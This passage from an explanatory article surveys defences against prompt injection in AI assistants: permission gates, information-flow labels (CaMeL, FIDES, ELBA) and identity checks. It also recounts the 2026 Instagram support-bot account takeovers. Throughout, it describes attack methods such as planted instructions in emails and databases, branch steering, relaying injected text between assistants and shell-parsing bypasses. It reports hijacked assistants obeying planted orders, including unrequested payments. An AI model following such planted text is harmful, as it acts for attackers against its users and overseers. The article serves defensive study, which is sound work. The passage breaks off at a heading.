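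With the strictest gate in place, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 percent of episodes, but the gate stopped nearly all of these calls. It did little to disrupt legitimate work. In 78 episodes without an attack, the larger model completed 99 percent of its tasks with or without the gate. The smaller model completed 71 percent with the gate and 50 percent without it, because the gate also blocked unauthorised calls that the model made by mistake.

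The result for task-bound permissions is partly due to the test's design, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. The gate's rules matched the judging program's list of authorised actions, whereas a real firm will forget some rules. In a simulation with a hijacked model, the researchers removed rules at random and scored the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10. The average rose from 0.69 with all the rules to 1.62 with 80 percent of them and 3.21 with 60 percent.

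Another defence works inside the model's input, marking outside text as untrusted and having the model screen it for attacks. This cut the larger model's failures to zero, compared with 8 percent for the strictest gate, but let through 10 percent with the smaller model. Nobody in the study tried to write attacks that would get past the screening, so the zero is weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. These models are also far weaker than current ones, which makes them a poor guide to how often a current assistant would obey planted text. Their weakness matters less for the gate, because it can admit the same set of actions whichever model proposes them.

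### Why shell commands are the hard case

The payment tool takes a supplier, an account and an amount, and the gate can check each of them. A shell, the program that runs commands typed as text, takes a single argument, a line in a small programming language. One line can run several programs, feed the output of one into another, and write the result to a file. To judge the line, the gate has to work out what the shell will do with it, and an attacker can exploit any difference between the gate's interpretation and the shell's.

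Coding assistants can do little without a shell. Many therefore keep a list of commands treated as harmless and ask the user before running anything else. Two published flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, show how this can fail. An attacker could exploit both through indirect prompt injection.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a vulnerability caused by an overly broad list of safe commands. The list let Anthropic's assistant read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.4.

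The other flaw was in the code that interpreted commands. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), the validator mishandled how the shell separates words and how programs abbreviate their options, so it could classify a command as read-only when the command would run an attacker's code. Version 1.0.93 fixed this, but similar errors kept turning up. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24053* describes a later one, in which the validator misparsed syntax specific to one shell and let the assistant write files outside its permitted folder. Anthropic patched that in version 2.0.74.

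Each patch corrects only one misreading, and shells have much more syntax that a validator could misread. It is safer to replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that runs the project's tests and takes no arguments. Where that is too restrictive, the application can start a program directly and pass each argument separately, much as a parameterised query keeps user input separate from the database command. The validator can also block any line it cannot fully interpret. An assistant that needs a free-form shell should run in an isolated environment with no network access or secrets, to limit the damage if the validator makes a mistake.

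### Who writes the rules

The office assistant has three tools, so somebody at the firm or its software supplier can write its rules in an afternoon. Writing rules is harder when an assistant has a hundred tools and gets requests that nobody can predict. Researchers have tried having developers write the rules, having a compiler generate them from a written policy, and having a language model write new ones for each task.

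*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a small language for restricting an assistant's commands. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on its arguments. The gate checks the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, it returns an error message explaining why, so that the assistant can look for another way to finish the task.

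Hand-written rules of this kind can work very well. An earlier version of *Progent* reported that they cut the attack success rate from 39.9 percent to zero on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of planted instructions in banking, Slack (workplace chat), travel and office tasks. But it is easier to write rules for the benchmark's tasks than for a real office's, because the benchmark's tasks are known in advance.

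#### Compiling a written policy

Many organisations already have written rules about who may pay whom. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns such documents into rules for a gate. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, a majority vote decides which to keep, and ordinary code checks them before use. The gate then applies the rules without calling a model.

The checks were essential. An online shop's policy told staff to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past that step. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. In a separate run without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop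 rules could not work.

Broken rules can also let attacks through unnoticed. Some of the rules compiled for AgentDojo referred to an argument named "recipient", but the mail tool's argument was named "recipients", so these rules never applied to any email. In the office tasks, where most of the rules had such a mismatch, attacks succeeded 7.7 percent of the time, about as often as with no gate (7.3 percent). After the researchers added a check for mismatches and compiled the policy again, none succeeded.

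A third kind of fault shows up only in use. One compiled rule for a telecom company banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to send them. Yu and colleagues caught the fault by replaying old transcripts through the gate, where the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations. A firm that writes its rules by hand can do the same with last month's tool calls, and should also test each rule with at least one call it ought to block.

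For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the compiler produced three rules:

- Money may go only to someone the account holder has named or has dealt with before.
- A new password may come only from the account holder.
- The assistant may not make a change that nothing in the account holder's own messages asks for.

Of 288 attacks, 46.5 percent succeeded without the gate and none succeeded with it, although the assistant still tried to carry out the attacker's order in 122 cases. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them. They revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks, so it would probably disrupt such tasks slightly more elsewhere than it did in this test.

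The zero excludes some unwanted payments. In 8 of the 288 cases, the assistant responded to the planted text by paying someone already in the transaction history, which the rules permit. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and moved 41,250 dollars, including 40,000 sent in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. The rule about requested changes should have caught this, but it treated any payment to a known recipient as requested. The office assistant's rules would have blocked these instalments both by tying each payment to the task and by capping the session's total.

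The compiled rules also block some honest work, and how much depends on the job:

| AgentDojo tasks | Completed without gate | Completed with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In most of the banking tasks, the user names the recipient or has paid them before. In the Slack tasks, the assistant often has to open a link or message a channel that it found by reading, so a rule against acting on anything the user did not name blocks these legitimate actions along with the attacks. Provenance labels allow finer distinctions. But a bill that is the only source for a new account number remains a problem even in banking, and the gate blocked that payment too.

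#### A new set of rules for each task

A fixed set of rules has to suit every task, so it will be too loose for some and too strict for others. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes new rules for each request and ordinary code enforces them. The model receives only information that the developer trusts, such as the request itself, the names of folders and the user's email contacts. It never receives the contents of emails, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the rules.

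For a request to answer urgent work emails, for example, the model wrote rules that let the assistant send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The rules also stopped it from deleting anything. They are sensible but brittle, since they would block an urgent reply without that word in its subject line.

In a small trial of 20 tasks, an assistant with Conseca completed 12.0 on average, compared with 14.0 without any rules. With a fixed rule against all changes, it completed none. The trial also included a planted email asking the assistant to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but the trial tested only one attack.

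The exception points to a weakness that Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If the user asks the assistant to do what the manager's email says, the model has to write the rules without knowing what the email says. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it cannot distinguish a single email from the first of a thousand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this, in which a hijacked assistant predicts the rules and combines permitted steps into a harmful whole. Caps on totals help against harm from repetition but not against harm from combining permitted steps.

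The current version of *Progent* tries to solve the problem of instructions in emails by letting the rules change during the task. A model writes the first set from the user's request and proposes revisions as the assistant learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow no calls that the old ones blocked, the revision counts as narrowing and takes effect at once. Any other revision counts as an expansion and needs approval.

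In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the assistant to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model that revises the rules proposes an expansion to add tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the assistant has looked up the account, the rules narrow so that it can post only there. One of the recent emails contains a planted order to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this order misleads the model that revises the rules, permission to send email would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

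The solver can prove that a revision allows something new, but it can't determine whether the user would want it. Alice's tasks and the stranger's order both arrive by email and lead to a request for more permissions, so the approver has to tell them apart. Only 6 percent of revisions on AgentDojo needed approval, which is manageable.

Shi and colleagues report that model-written rules cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The approver in these tests accepted every expansion, as a careless user might, so the improvement came entirely from the model writing good rules. The first set of rules, before any revisions, cut the rate to 2.5 percent.

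Yu and colleagues ran the model-written version of *Progent* on their own banking tests and got a weaker result, with 5.6 percent of attacks succeeding. They have an interest in the comparison and used a smaller model than Shi and colleagues did, but their explanation is convincing. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two requests to pay a bill, such as one to pay it "like last month". Neither request named the account, so rules based on the request could not specify it, and the attacker's account number was accepted. The manager's request to deal with the morning's invoices doesn't name the account either.

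For most firms, it is probably best if people write the limits that should hold for every task, which a model may then narrow for the task at hand. *Progent* supports this with fixed rules that the gate applies first, so a call they forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes. For the office assistant, the firm would set the accounts and the 500-euro limit, and a model would work out which suppliers a request covers. If the model got this wrong, an attacker could at worst trigger payments of up to 500 euros to real suppliers, within the session's cap.

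### How often a gate interrupts honest work

People tend to switch off a gate that keeps interrupting them. Zhao and colleagues report an unusually low interruption rate for the defence they built around OpenClaw. The defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for suspicious phrases before the model reads it. The second is a gate that examines each proposed call, including its arguments, its estimated cost and whether the session has already accessed sensitive data. If several rules apply, the gate applies the strictest one.

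With this defence and the model GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate on LivePI fell from 27.2 percent to zero. In 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, PinchBench, the assistant made 899 tool calls. The gate sent eight to a person for review and blocked one, interrupting 1.00 percent of calls.

Zhao and colleagues warn against reading this as a general result. They tailored the defence to LivePI by adding seven rules that correspond closely to the attackers' five goals and cover matters such as cryptocurrency wallets, firewall settings and access to email. They tested it with only one model. In arriving at zero, they also counted an attack as stopped if the gate sent it for review, which assumes that the reviewer would have refused it.

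The gate interrupted few calls because it allows any call that triggers no rule, rather than denying by default, and the seven added rules did not cover many of the tools that PinchBench uses. The researchers expect more interruptions where an assistant handles more sensitive resources. The rate per task could also be higher than the rate per call, since the nine interruptions could have affected as many as 9 of the 123 tasks, or 7 percent. A firm can measure its own rate by running its gate for a few weeks in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them.

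### Permitted actions with false content

Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest gate let through 2 of 156 attacks with the smaller Qwen model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. All 14 came from the same task, writing a status report on the pressure in a piece of equipment. The attacks planted text instructing the assistant to report something false. Because the task authorised the assistant to write that report, it used the correct tool and file, and only the content was wrong.

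These counts are probably too low, because the judging program detected a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase. In the simulation with a hijacked model, false or harmful content got through in permitted actions in 23.1 percent of episodes. This content included false reports and emails with a link to a fraudulent website.

The average harm in that simulation was only 0.69 out of 10, but the researchers scored each action by the tool it used, so writing a file counted as 3, whatever the file said, and changing an industrial control setting counted as 9. If an engineer relies on a report that wrongly gives the pressure as normal, the result could be as bad as a wrong setting. Aljumaily and colleagues advise operators who share this concern to send such reports to a human reviewer, since further argument checks would not help.

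The office assistant can fail in the same way. It might send a customer the wrong price or pay 490 euros into Brandt Paper's real account for paper that never arrived, and both calls would satisfy every rule on the firm's list.

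## Check where a command's contents came from

Under rules about form and range, a payment of 480 euros passes or fails regardless of whether the manager typed the figure or a stranger put it in an email. The firm can avoid this problem for bank accounts by keeping a list, because each supplier has one correct account. But nobody can list every correct amount or message wording in advance, so for arguments like these the gate has to check where they came from.

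### How labels travel

Information-flow control, a method dating from the 1970s, tracks where a command's contents came from. The system labels each piece of data on arrival, every value computed from that data inherits a label, and the gate checks the labels on a command's arguments before the command runs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the method to AI assistants in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

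The simplest labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". If the system computes z from x and y, then

`label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)`

where ⊔, called the join, gives the less trusted of the two. Labels for confidentiality follow the same pattern, except that each one is a list of permitted readers and the join keeps only the readers on both lists. If the manager and the clerk may read an invoice but only the manager may read the payroll, then only the manager may read a summary of both.

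Costa and colleagues give the gate two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if it derives entirely from trusted data. Data may be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule limits what a planted instruction can leak, but does not stop the instruction from working.

Nobody can reliably say which words of a language model's input shaped its output, so the output has to inherit the labels of everything the model has read. Once the office assistant opens one email, all its later commands count as untrusted and the gate blocks every payment. The system therefore has to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

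### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this with two models, an arrangement that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how it works. For the manager's request to pay Brandt Paper's invoice, it might produce this plan:

```
mail    = read_mail(sender="Brandt Paper", date="today")
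amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due?", mail, type=Amount)
account = look_up_account("Brandt Paper")
pay_invoice("Brandt Paper", account, amount)
```

The third line consults the supplier register, the firm's own list of its 20 suppliers and their accounts. The system works as follows:

1. A planning model receives the manager's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It never sees the email.
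2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the email, stores it under the name `mail`, and records where it came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the amount with the email's label, and the account with the register's label.
5. Before the payment runs, a short function written by the developer examines the command, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

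Text planted in the email may well fool the quarantined model, but the worst result is a wrong amount. The text cannot add a payment to the cleaning company, because the plan was complete before anyone opened the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add one.

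According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The average drop of seven percentage points is modest, but the drop varies widely between kinds of task.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) also gives a mathematical proof of the underlying logic. It models such assistants in a small programming language and shows that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted, provided the labels are right to begin with. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also assumes a trustworthy user, leaves out side channels (indirect leaks, for example through timing) and has the extra cost of a second model. The assumption of a trustworthy user matters most to the firm, because CaMeL would treat a plan written from the dishonest clerk's request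 as trusted.

### Which values an email may supply

One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted data. This would block every invoice the office assistant receives, because the amount is only in the email. The firm has to decide separately for each argument:

| Value | Required source | May an email supply it? |
|---|---|---|
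| Supplier to pay | The manager's request | No |
| Bank account | The supplier register | No |
| Amount | The invoice | Yes, as a number above 0 and at most 500 euros |
| Recipient of a message | The manager's request or the address book | No |
| Text of a message | Anything the recipient may read | Yes |

With these rules, an account number planted in the paper invoice has no effect, because no step in the plan reads one. The email about the new bank account has no effect either. The assistant pays 480 euros into the account on file, so a fraudster gets nothing. If the supplier really has changed banks, payments will go to the old account until someone updates the register.

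An attacker could still manipulate the amount, since a forged invoice within the limit would pass. If the firm keeps a record of its orders, the gate could compare the invoice with the order and stop any payment that does not match.

This approach also works for the manager's vaguer request to deal with the morning's invoices. The plan can be to look for an invoice from each of the 20 suppliers in the register and pay each one found. Emails then affect whether a supplier gets paid and how much, but they cannot add a payee.

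This protection depends on who can write to the register. In Costa and colleagues' design, stored data also inherits labels, so an account number that an assistant copied from an email into the register would remain untrusted. Otherwise, an attacker could use one email to change the register and a second to trigger the payment. Labels do not help if the clerk types in the accomplice's account number, because the entry would be labelled trusted.

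The table lets an email supply message text, so that text needs other protection. The label could trigger a review instead of a refusal. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation of a hijacked model, having a person review such actions after the assistant had read untrusted text cut the average harm with the strictest gate in place from 0.69 to 0.26. The researchers assumed how often the reviewer would notice a problem, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

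### Building on CaMeL

CaMeL applies its rules as the plan runs, so a violation may not be detected until the last line. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it starts. It maps every path the plan could take, and a program called a model checker searches the map for violations. If the checker finds one, the planning model receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan. Checking in advance also allows rules about whole tasks, such as requiring a security team's assistant to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The map simplifies loops, so the checker may reject some safe plans.

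Another weakness appears when assistants give each other work. The firm might sensibly use one assistant to read mail and another to make payments, but the first assistant's messages then become the second's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this. They gave a coordinating assistant two helpers, one to query a database of job applicants and one to send messages, and protected all three with CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to go to Julie on Slack.

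The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two assistants safely treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator then put the summary, including the planted text, into its instructions to the messaging assistant. That assistant's planning model treated those instructions as its user's request and added a line to its plan that emailed the data out.

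The fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between assistants separately, with the labels attached to the data. On a version of AgentDojo with several assistants, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each assistant ran its own copy, and never with multi-CaMeL. Though small, the last improvement matters because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as the messaging example shows. Assistants complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss is modest with the strongest models.

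### FIDES

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. It gives the planning model each tool's result, with variable names in place of any untrusted parts. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model answer questions about them. It can also read the contents itself, but FIDES then treats everything it does afterwards as untrusted.

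FIDES can also make limited use of untrusted answers. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if there is one. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. Planted text can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction, so the developer may decide to let the planning model act on it. In response to a second question, the quarantined model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.

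Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without these restricted answers, which few of the benchmark's tasks need. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. They also measured how many tasks each assistant completed when nobody attacked it, and classified the tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the assistant reads:

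| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with labels and rules | FIDES with rules | Tasks that depend on what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding text in variables lets the assistant complete some of the tasks it would fail under the rules alone, except in travel, where the rules already permit most of the tools and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because several tasks require the assistant to read a file and carry out its instructions, which the rules forbid.

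### Labels as types

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses type checking, a safeguard that programming languages already have. A type is a category of value, such as a number or a date, and a function accepts only the types its author chose. In the paper's system, ELBA, the model acts by writing programs in the language Haskell. A type checker examines each program before it runs and rejects any that breaks the rules.

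A developer could define a type called `RegisteredAccount` that only the register lookup can create, and make the payment tool accept only that type. A program that took an account number from an email and passed it to the payment tool would then fail the check. Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on bibliographies, with a type for entries fetched from a publications database. An ordinary assistant got details wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations, while ELBA made no such errors in 925.

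ELBA uses an existing Haskell library, LIO, for labels that are known only once the program is running. ELBA differs from CaMeL mainly in letting a model keep using tools after reading untrusted text, but with reduced privileges. The assistant can therefore plan its next step after reading the text.

The researchers compared the two systems on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. These are the numbers completed without an attack:

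| Model | CaMeL with rules | ELBA with rules | CaMeL without rules | ELBA without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 10 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 14 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute CaMeL's low scores to its separation of planning from reading, but their table only partly supports this. CaMeL without rules still separates the two, and it did about as well as ELBA without rules. Most of the loss came from CaMeL's rules. The researchers wrote new rules for ELBA in a different style, which may explain some of its lead. ELBA also took about three times as long to run.

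These models ignored all of the benchmark's attacks, even without rules, so none worked on either system. To simulate a more successful attacker, Zhou and colleagues altered ELBA so that a model that encountered planted text received that text as its only instruction. Without rules, 16 to 42 percent of attacks then succeeded, depending on the model. With rules, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of tasks completed during the attacks fell from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent. The researchers did not run this test on CaMeL.

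### When the next step depends on what it reads

The main objection to separating planning from reading is that it rules out context-dependent tasks, which cannot be planned from the request alone. Examples include working through a to-do list or following the setup instructions in a project's readme file. Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 defences and judged that 34, including CaMeL, cannot handle such tasks on their own. They counted FIDES and Progent among the seven that can.

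To measure the problem, they built a benchmark called AgentPI with five kinds of task, each with a matching attack:

- The user says which tool to use next, and the attacker tries to switch it for another.
- The assistant takes an argument from what it reads, and the attacker alters it, for example by changing an account number.
- The assistant chooses between two actions depending on a fact, and the attacker fakes the fact.
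- The assistant has to work something out, such as the lowest price, and the attacker corrupts the reasoning.
- The user tells the assistant to follow a document's instructions, and the attacker adds one.

Wang and colleagues tried eight defences with the model GPT-4o-mini. Four of them only reword or mark up the model's input, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. These barely affected usefulness or cost, and gave little protection. The other four control the use of tools, and their costs varied widely:

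| Defence | Method | Time, relative to no defence | Input tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield | Checks that each instruction and tool call serves the user's task | 311% | 178% |
| Melon | Runs the task again with the user's request masked, and compares the tool calls | 192% | 213% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools the task does not need | 84% | 77% |
| *Progent* | Applies rules to each tool call | 79% | 104% |

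*Progent* and Melon stopped nearly all attempts to switch tools or add instructions to a document, because the resulting calls broke explicit limits. They did little against altered arguments, faked facts and corrupted reasoning, which lead to calls that the rules permit. Even without an attack, *Progent* completed fewer than 30 percent of the tasks, and it was fast partly because it blocked so much work early on.

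These results are weak evidence against provenance labels, because Wang and colleagues tested neither CaMeL nor FIDES and used one small model. Labels can stop attacks such as altering an account number, if the correct number is available from a trusted source. They offer less protection against faked information, such as an email falsely reporting that a delivery has arrived, if the user wants the assistant to act on that report.

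### Replies from the defenders

One reply is that fewer tasks depend on reading than it seems, because a planner can anticipate what the assistant might find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen. It writes a program in advance with many branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner, and a quarantined model checks each condition as the program runs. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

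With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, this system solved 57 percent of the tasks that the same model had solved without protection. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts works. On the first attempt, it was 28 percent. This is better than one might expect from a planner that cannot see the screen, but an assistant that makes payments cannot try five times and keep the best result.

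An attacker can also exploit the branches in an assistant's plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack. A rule about labels is hard to write here because the command is only a click at certain coordinates.

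A second reply comes from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026). In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, they argue that it is unfair to compare a protected assistant working alone with an unprotected one working alone, because nobody would allow the unprotected one to do so. It would have to ask a person before every consequential action, whereas labels show which of those actions the protected assistant can safely run without asking.

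On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary assistant needed 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. With nobody available to give approval, the ordinary assistant completed 24.3 percent of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Kolluri and colleagues reached 59.1 percent with Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model takes the rules into account and tries to avoid breaking them. Comparing assistants by how much they need approval seems fair for one that handles money, but less so for one whose owner would have let it run unsupervised anyway.

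Prudentia also lets the user endorse the email containing the to-do list, which then counts as trusted. This replaces ten separate approvals with one, but the user has to spot any planted item before the assistant starts. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will do so. A user who endorsed the to-do list in LivePI without reading it closely would have authorised the attacker's item too.

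## Establish who is giving the command

Provenance labels mark the manager's request as trusted, and CaMeL builds its whole plan from that request. Both defences help only if the manager really sent the request. The system gives the same trust to someone who sits down at the manager's unlocked computer or copies the manager's name in a chat.

Most software uses a login to establish who is giving a command. Assistants should also have ordinary software establish identity before the model runs. If developers instead rely on the model to judge users' answers about who they are, an attacker can talk it into accepting a false one.

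### From the login to the gate

For the office assistant, authentication and authorisation could work like this:

1. Before the conversation starts, the manager logs in to the application with a password and a second proof, such as a code from a phone. The application opens a session and stores the manager's user ID in it.
2. When the model proposes a tool call, the application attaches the user ID from the session. The model never writes this part of the command.
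3. The gate looks up what that user may have the assistant do, and applies those permissions together with its other rules.
4. If the gate allows the call, the application runs it with a credential (a digital proof of permission) that carries only that user's rights and soon expires.
5. If the call would make a sensitive change, the gate first demands stronger proof of identity.

When the clerk asks for a payment, the gate might receive this:

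```
from the session   user=clerk-2  login=password+phone  time=09:02
from the model     pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt Paper",
                               account="...4471", amount=140.00)
```

Nothing anyone says or writes to the model can change the first line. Letting the model fill in an extra `requested_by` argument on the payment tool would be simpler, but an email claiming to come from the manager could then change the value. A note in the standing instructions about who is logged in has a similar weakness, so the gate should not rely on it, though it does help the model open the right calendar.

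The permissions themselves can fit in a small table:

| Who is asking | Read mail | Pay invoices | Change the assistant's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | All | Up to 500 euros | Yes, with stronger proof |
| Clerk | Invoices only | Up to 500 euros | No |
| Other members of a chat group | None | No | No |
| Nobody | All | No | No |

The last row covers background tasks that run when no one is logged in, such as sorting the mail before anyone arrives. For these, the assistant needs its own identity with few permissions, and any payment has to wait until a person logs in. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry may let background tasks run with the permissions of whoever installed the assistant, which are probably the broadest in the firm.

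Running the assistant with the requesting user's rights also fixes the confused deputy problem in its narrower sense. If an employee asks for everyone's salaries, the assistant opens the personnel database with that employee's rights, and the database denies access.

Group chats are harder to handle. The application can attach the right sender to each message, which the program in the LivePI group-chat attacks failed to do. But the model reads the whole conversation, so a command it issues after the manager's message may be influenced by someone else's. A cautious rule is to allow only commands that every participant is authorised to give on their own. Because everyone in the group can read the replies, this rule also helps prevent them from revealing information that some participants shouldn't see. However, a group that includes even one outsider can then do very little, and the manager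 has to open a private chat to pay an invoice.

### Stronger proof for sensitive changes

Step-up authentication requires stronger proof of identity before a more consequential action. A morning login is weak evidence of who is typing in the afternoon, but entering a code for every mailbox search would be tedious. The firm could let the ordinary login cover reading mail and paying known suppliers, and ask for fresh proof before anyone adds a user, edits the gate's rules, connects a new tool or changes the phone number that receives login codes.

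Proof of identity should cover only one action. If a manager approves adding a new clerk as a user, the approval should work once, only for that clerk, and expire after a few minutes. Otherwise, an attacker already inside the session could use it for something else.

The firm also has to send the request for proof to a phone or address it already had on file. An attacker who can choose where the code goes will receive it and pass the test, as happened on Instagram in 2026.

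### The Instagram takeovers

Meta, Instagram's owner, ran an AI-assisted support tool called High Touch Support for people locked out of their accounts. They could ask it to email them a password reset link. Between April 17 and May 31, 2026, attackers used it to obtain reset links for other people's accounts.

According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images. They also said they had hijacked short account names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that the intruders might also have got into connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

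The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225. This figure is better read as a maximum than as the "at least" 20,225 reported in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about the 37 users there, calls the company's count an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the accounts' real owners.

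The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* describes the steps shown in a video that the hackers circulated. After disguising their location, the attacker opened a chat with the support assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a verification code to that address. The attacker typed the code into the chat, got a password reset button, and took over the account.

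The code proved only that the attacker could read mail at the new address, because nobody had checked that the address belonged to the Instagram account.

#### A persuaded chatbot or a bug

Early press reports described a chatbot that complied too easily. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* emphasised how little the attackers had to say. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* cited experts who told Reuters that attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without independently verifying identity.

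Meta says in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug "in a separate code path" meant the system did not properly check whether the requested address matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent the link when it should have rejected the request.

Neither the press nor Meta had a full and disinterested view. The press relied largely on the hackers' videos and screenshots, although The Next Web reports that the news site TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in one video had received the code. Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI product, and its letter does not describe the faulty code in detail. Still, the two accounts agree on the most important point, that someone asked for access through an unknown address and the system provided it.

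The request that 404 Media published claimed that the account was the attacker's own but contained no elaborate story, so "persuaded" is probably too strong a word. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought the request hardly qualified as one.

The two explanations call for different repairs. If the model was too trusting, Meta could train or instruct it to be more suspicious. This would stop some attackers until they found better wording, and it would turn away some real users. If the code was at fault, the repair is to compare the requested address with the one on file and refuse to send a link when they differ. The attacker's wording would then not affect the result. Meta says it will add this check before relaunching the tool and run it before any password reset begins.

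The comparison is the right fix under either explanation. If attackers did persuade the model, the check would have blocked the reset it proposed. But a company that relies on Meta's explanation alone might fix the bug and leave the assistant with more power than it needs. Willison advises against connecting a support bot in a way that lets someone take over an account in one step. Meta has also begun reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms, which makes sense if the faulty code was separate from the assistant.

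The comparison also leaves out people who have lost access to the old mailbox. They need another form of proof, such as a device they registered earlier. The system could also notify the old address and wait a few days before changing anything, so the real owner has time to object.

#### What two-factor authentication stopped

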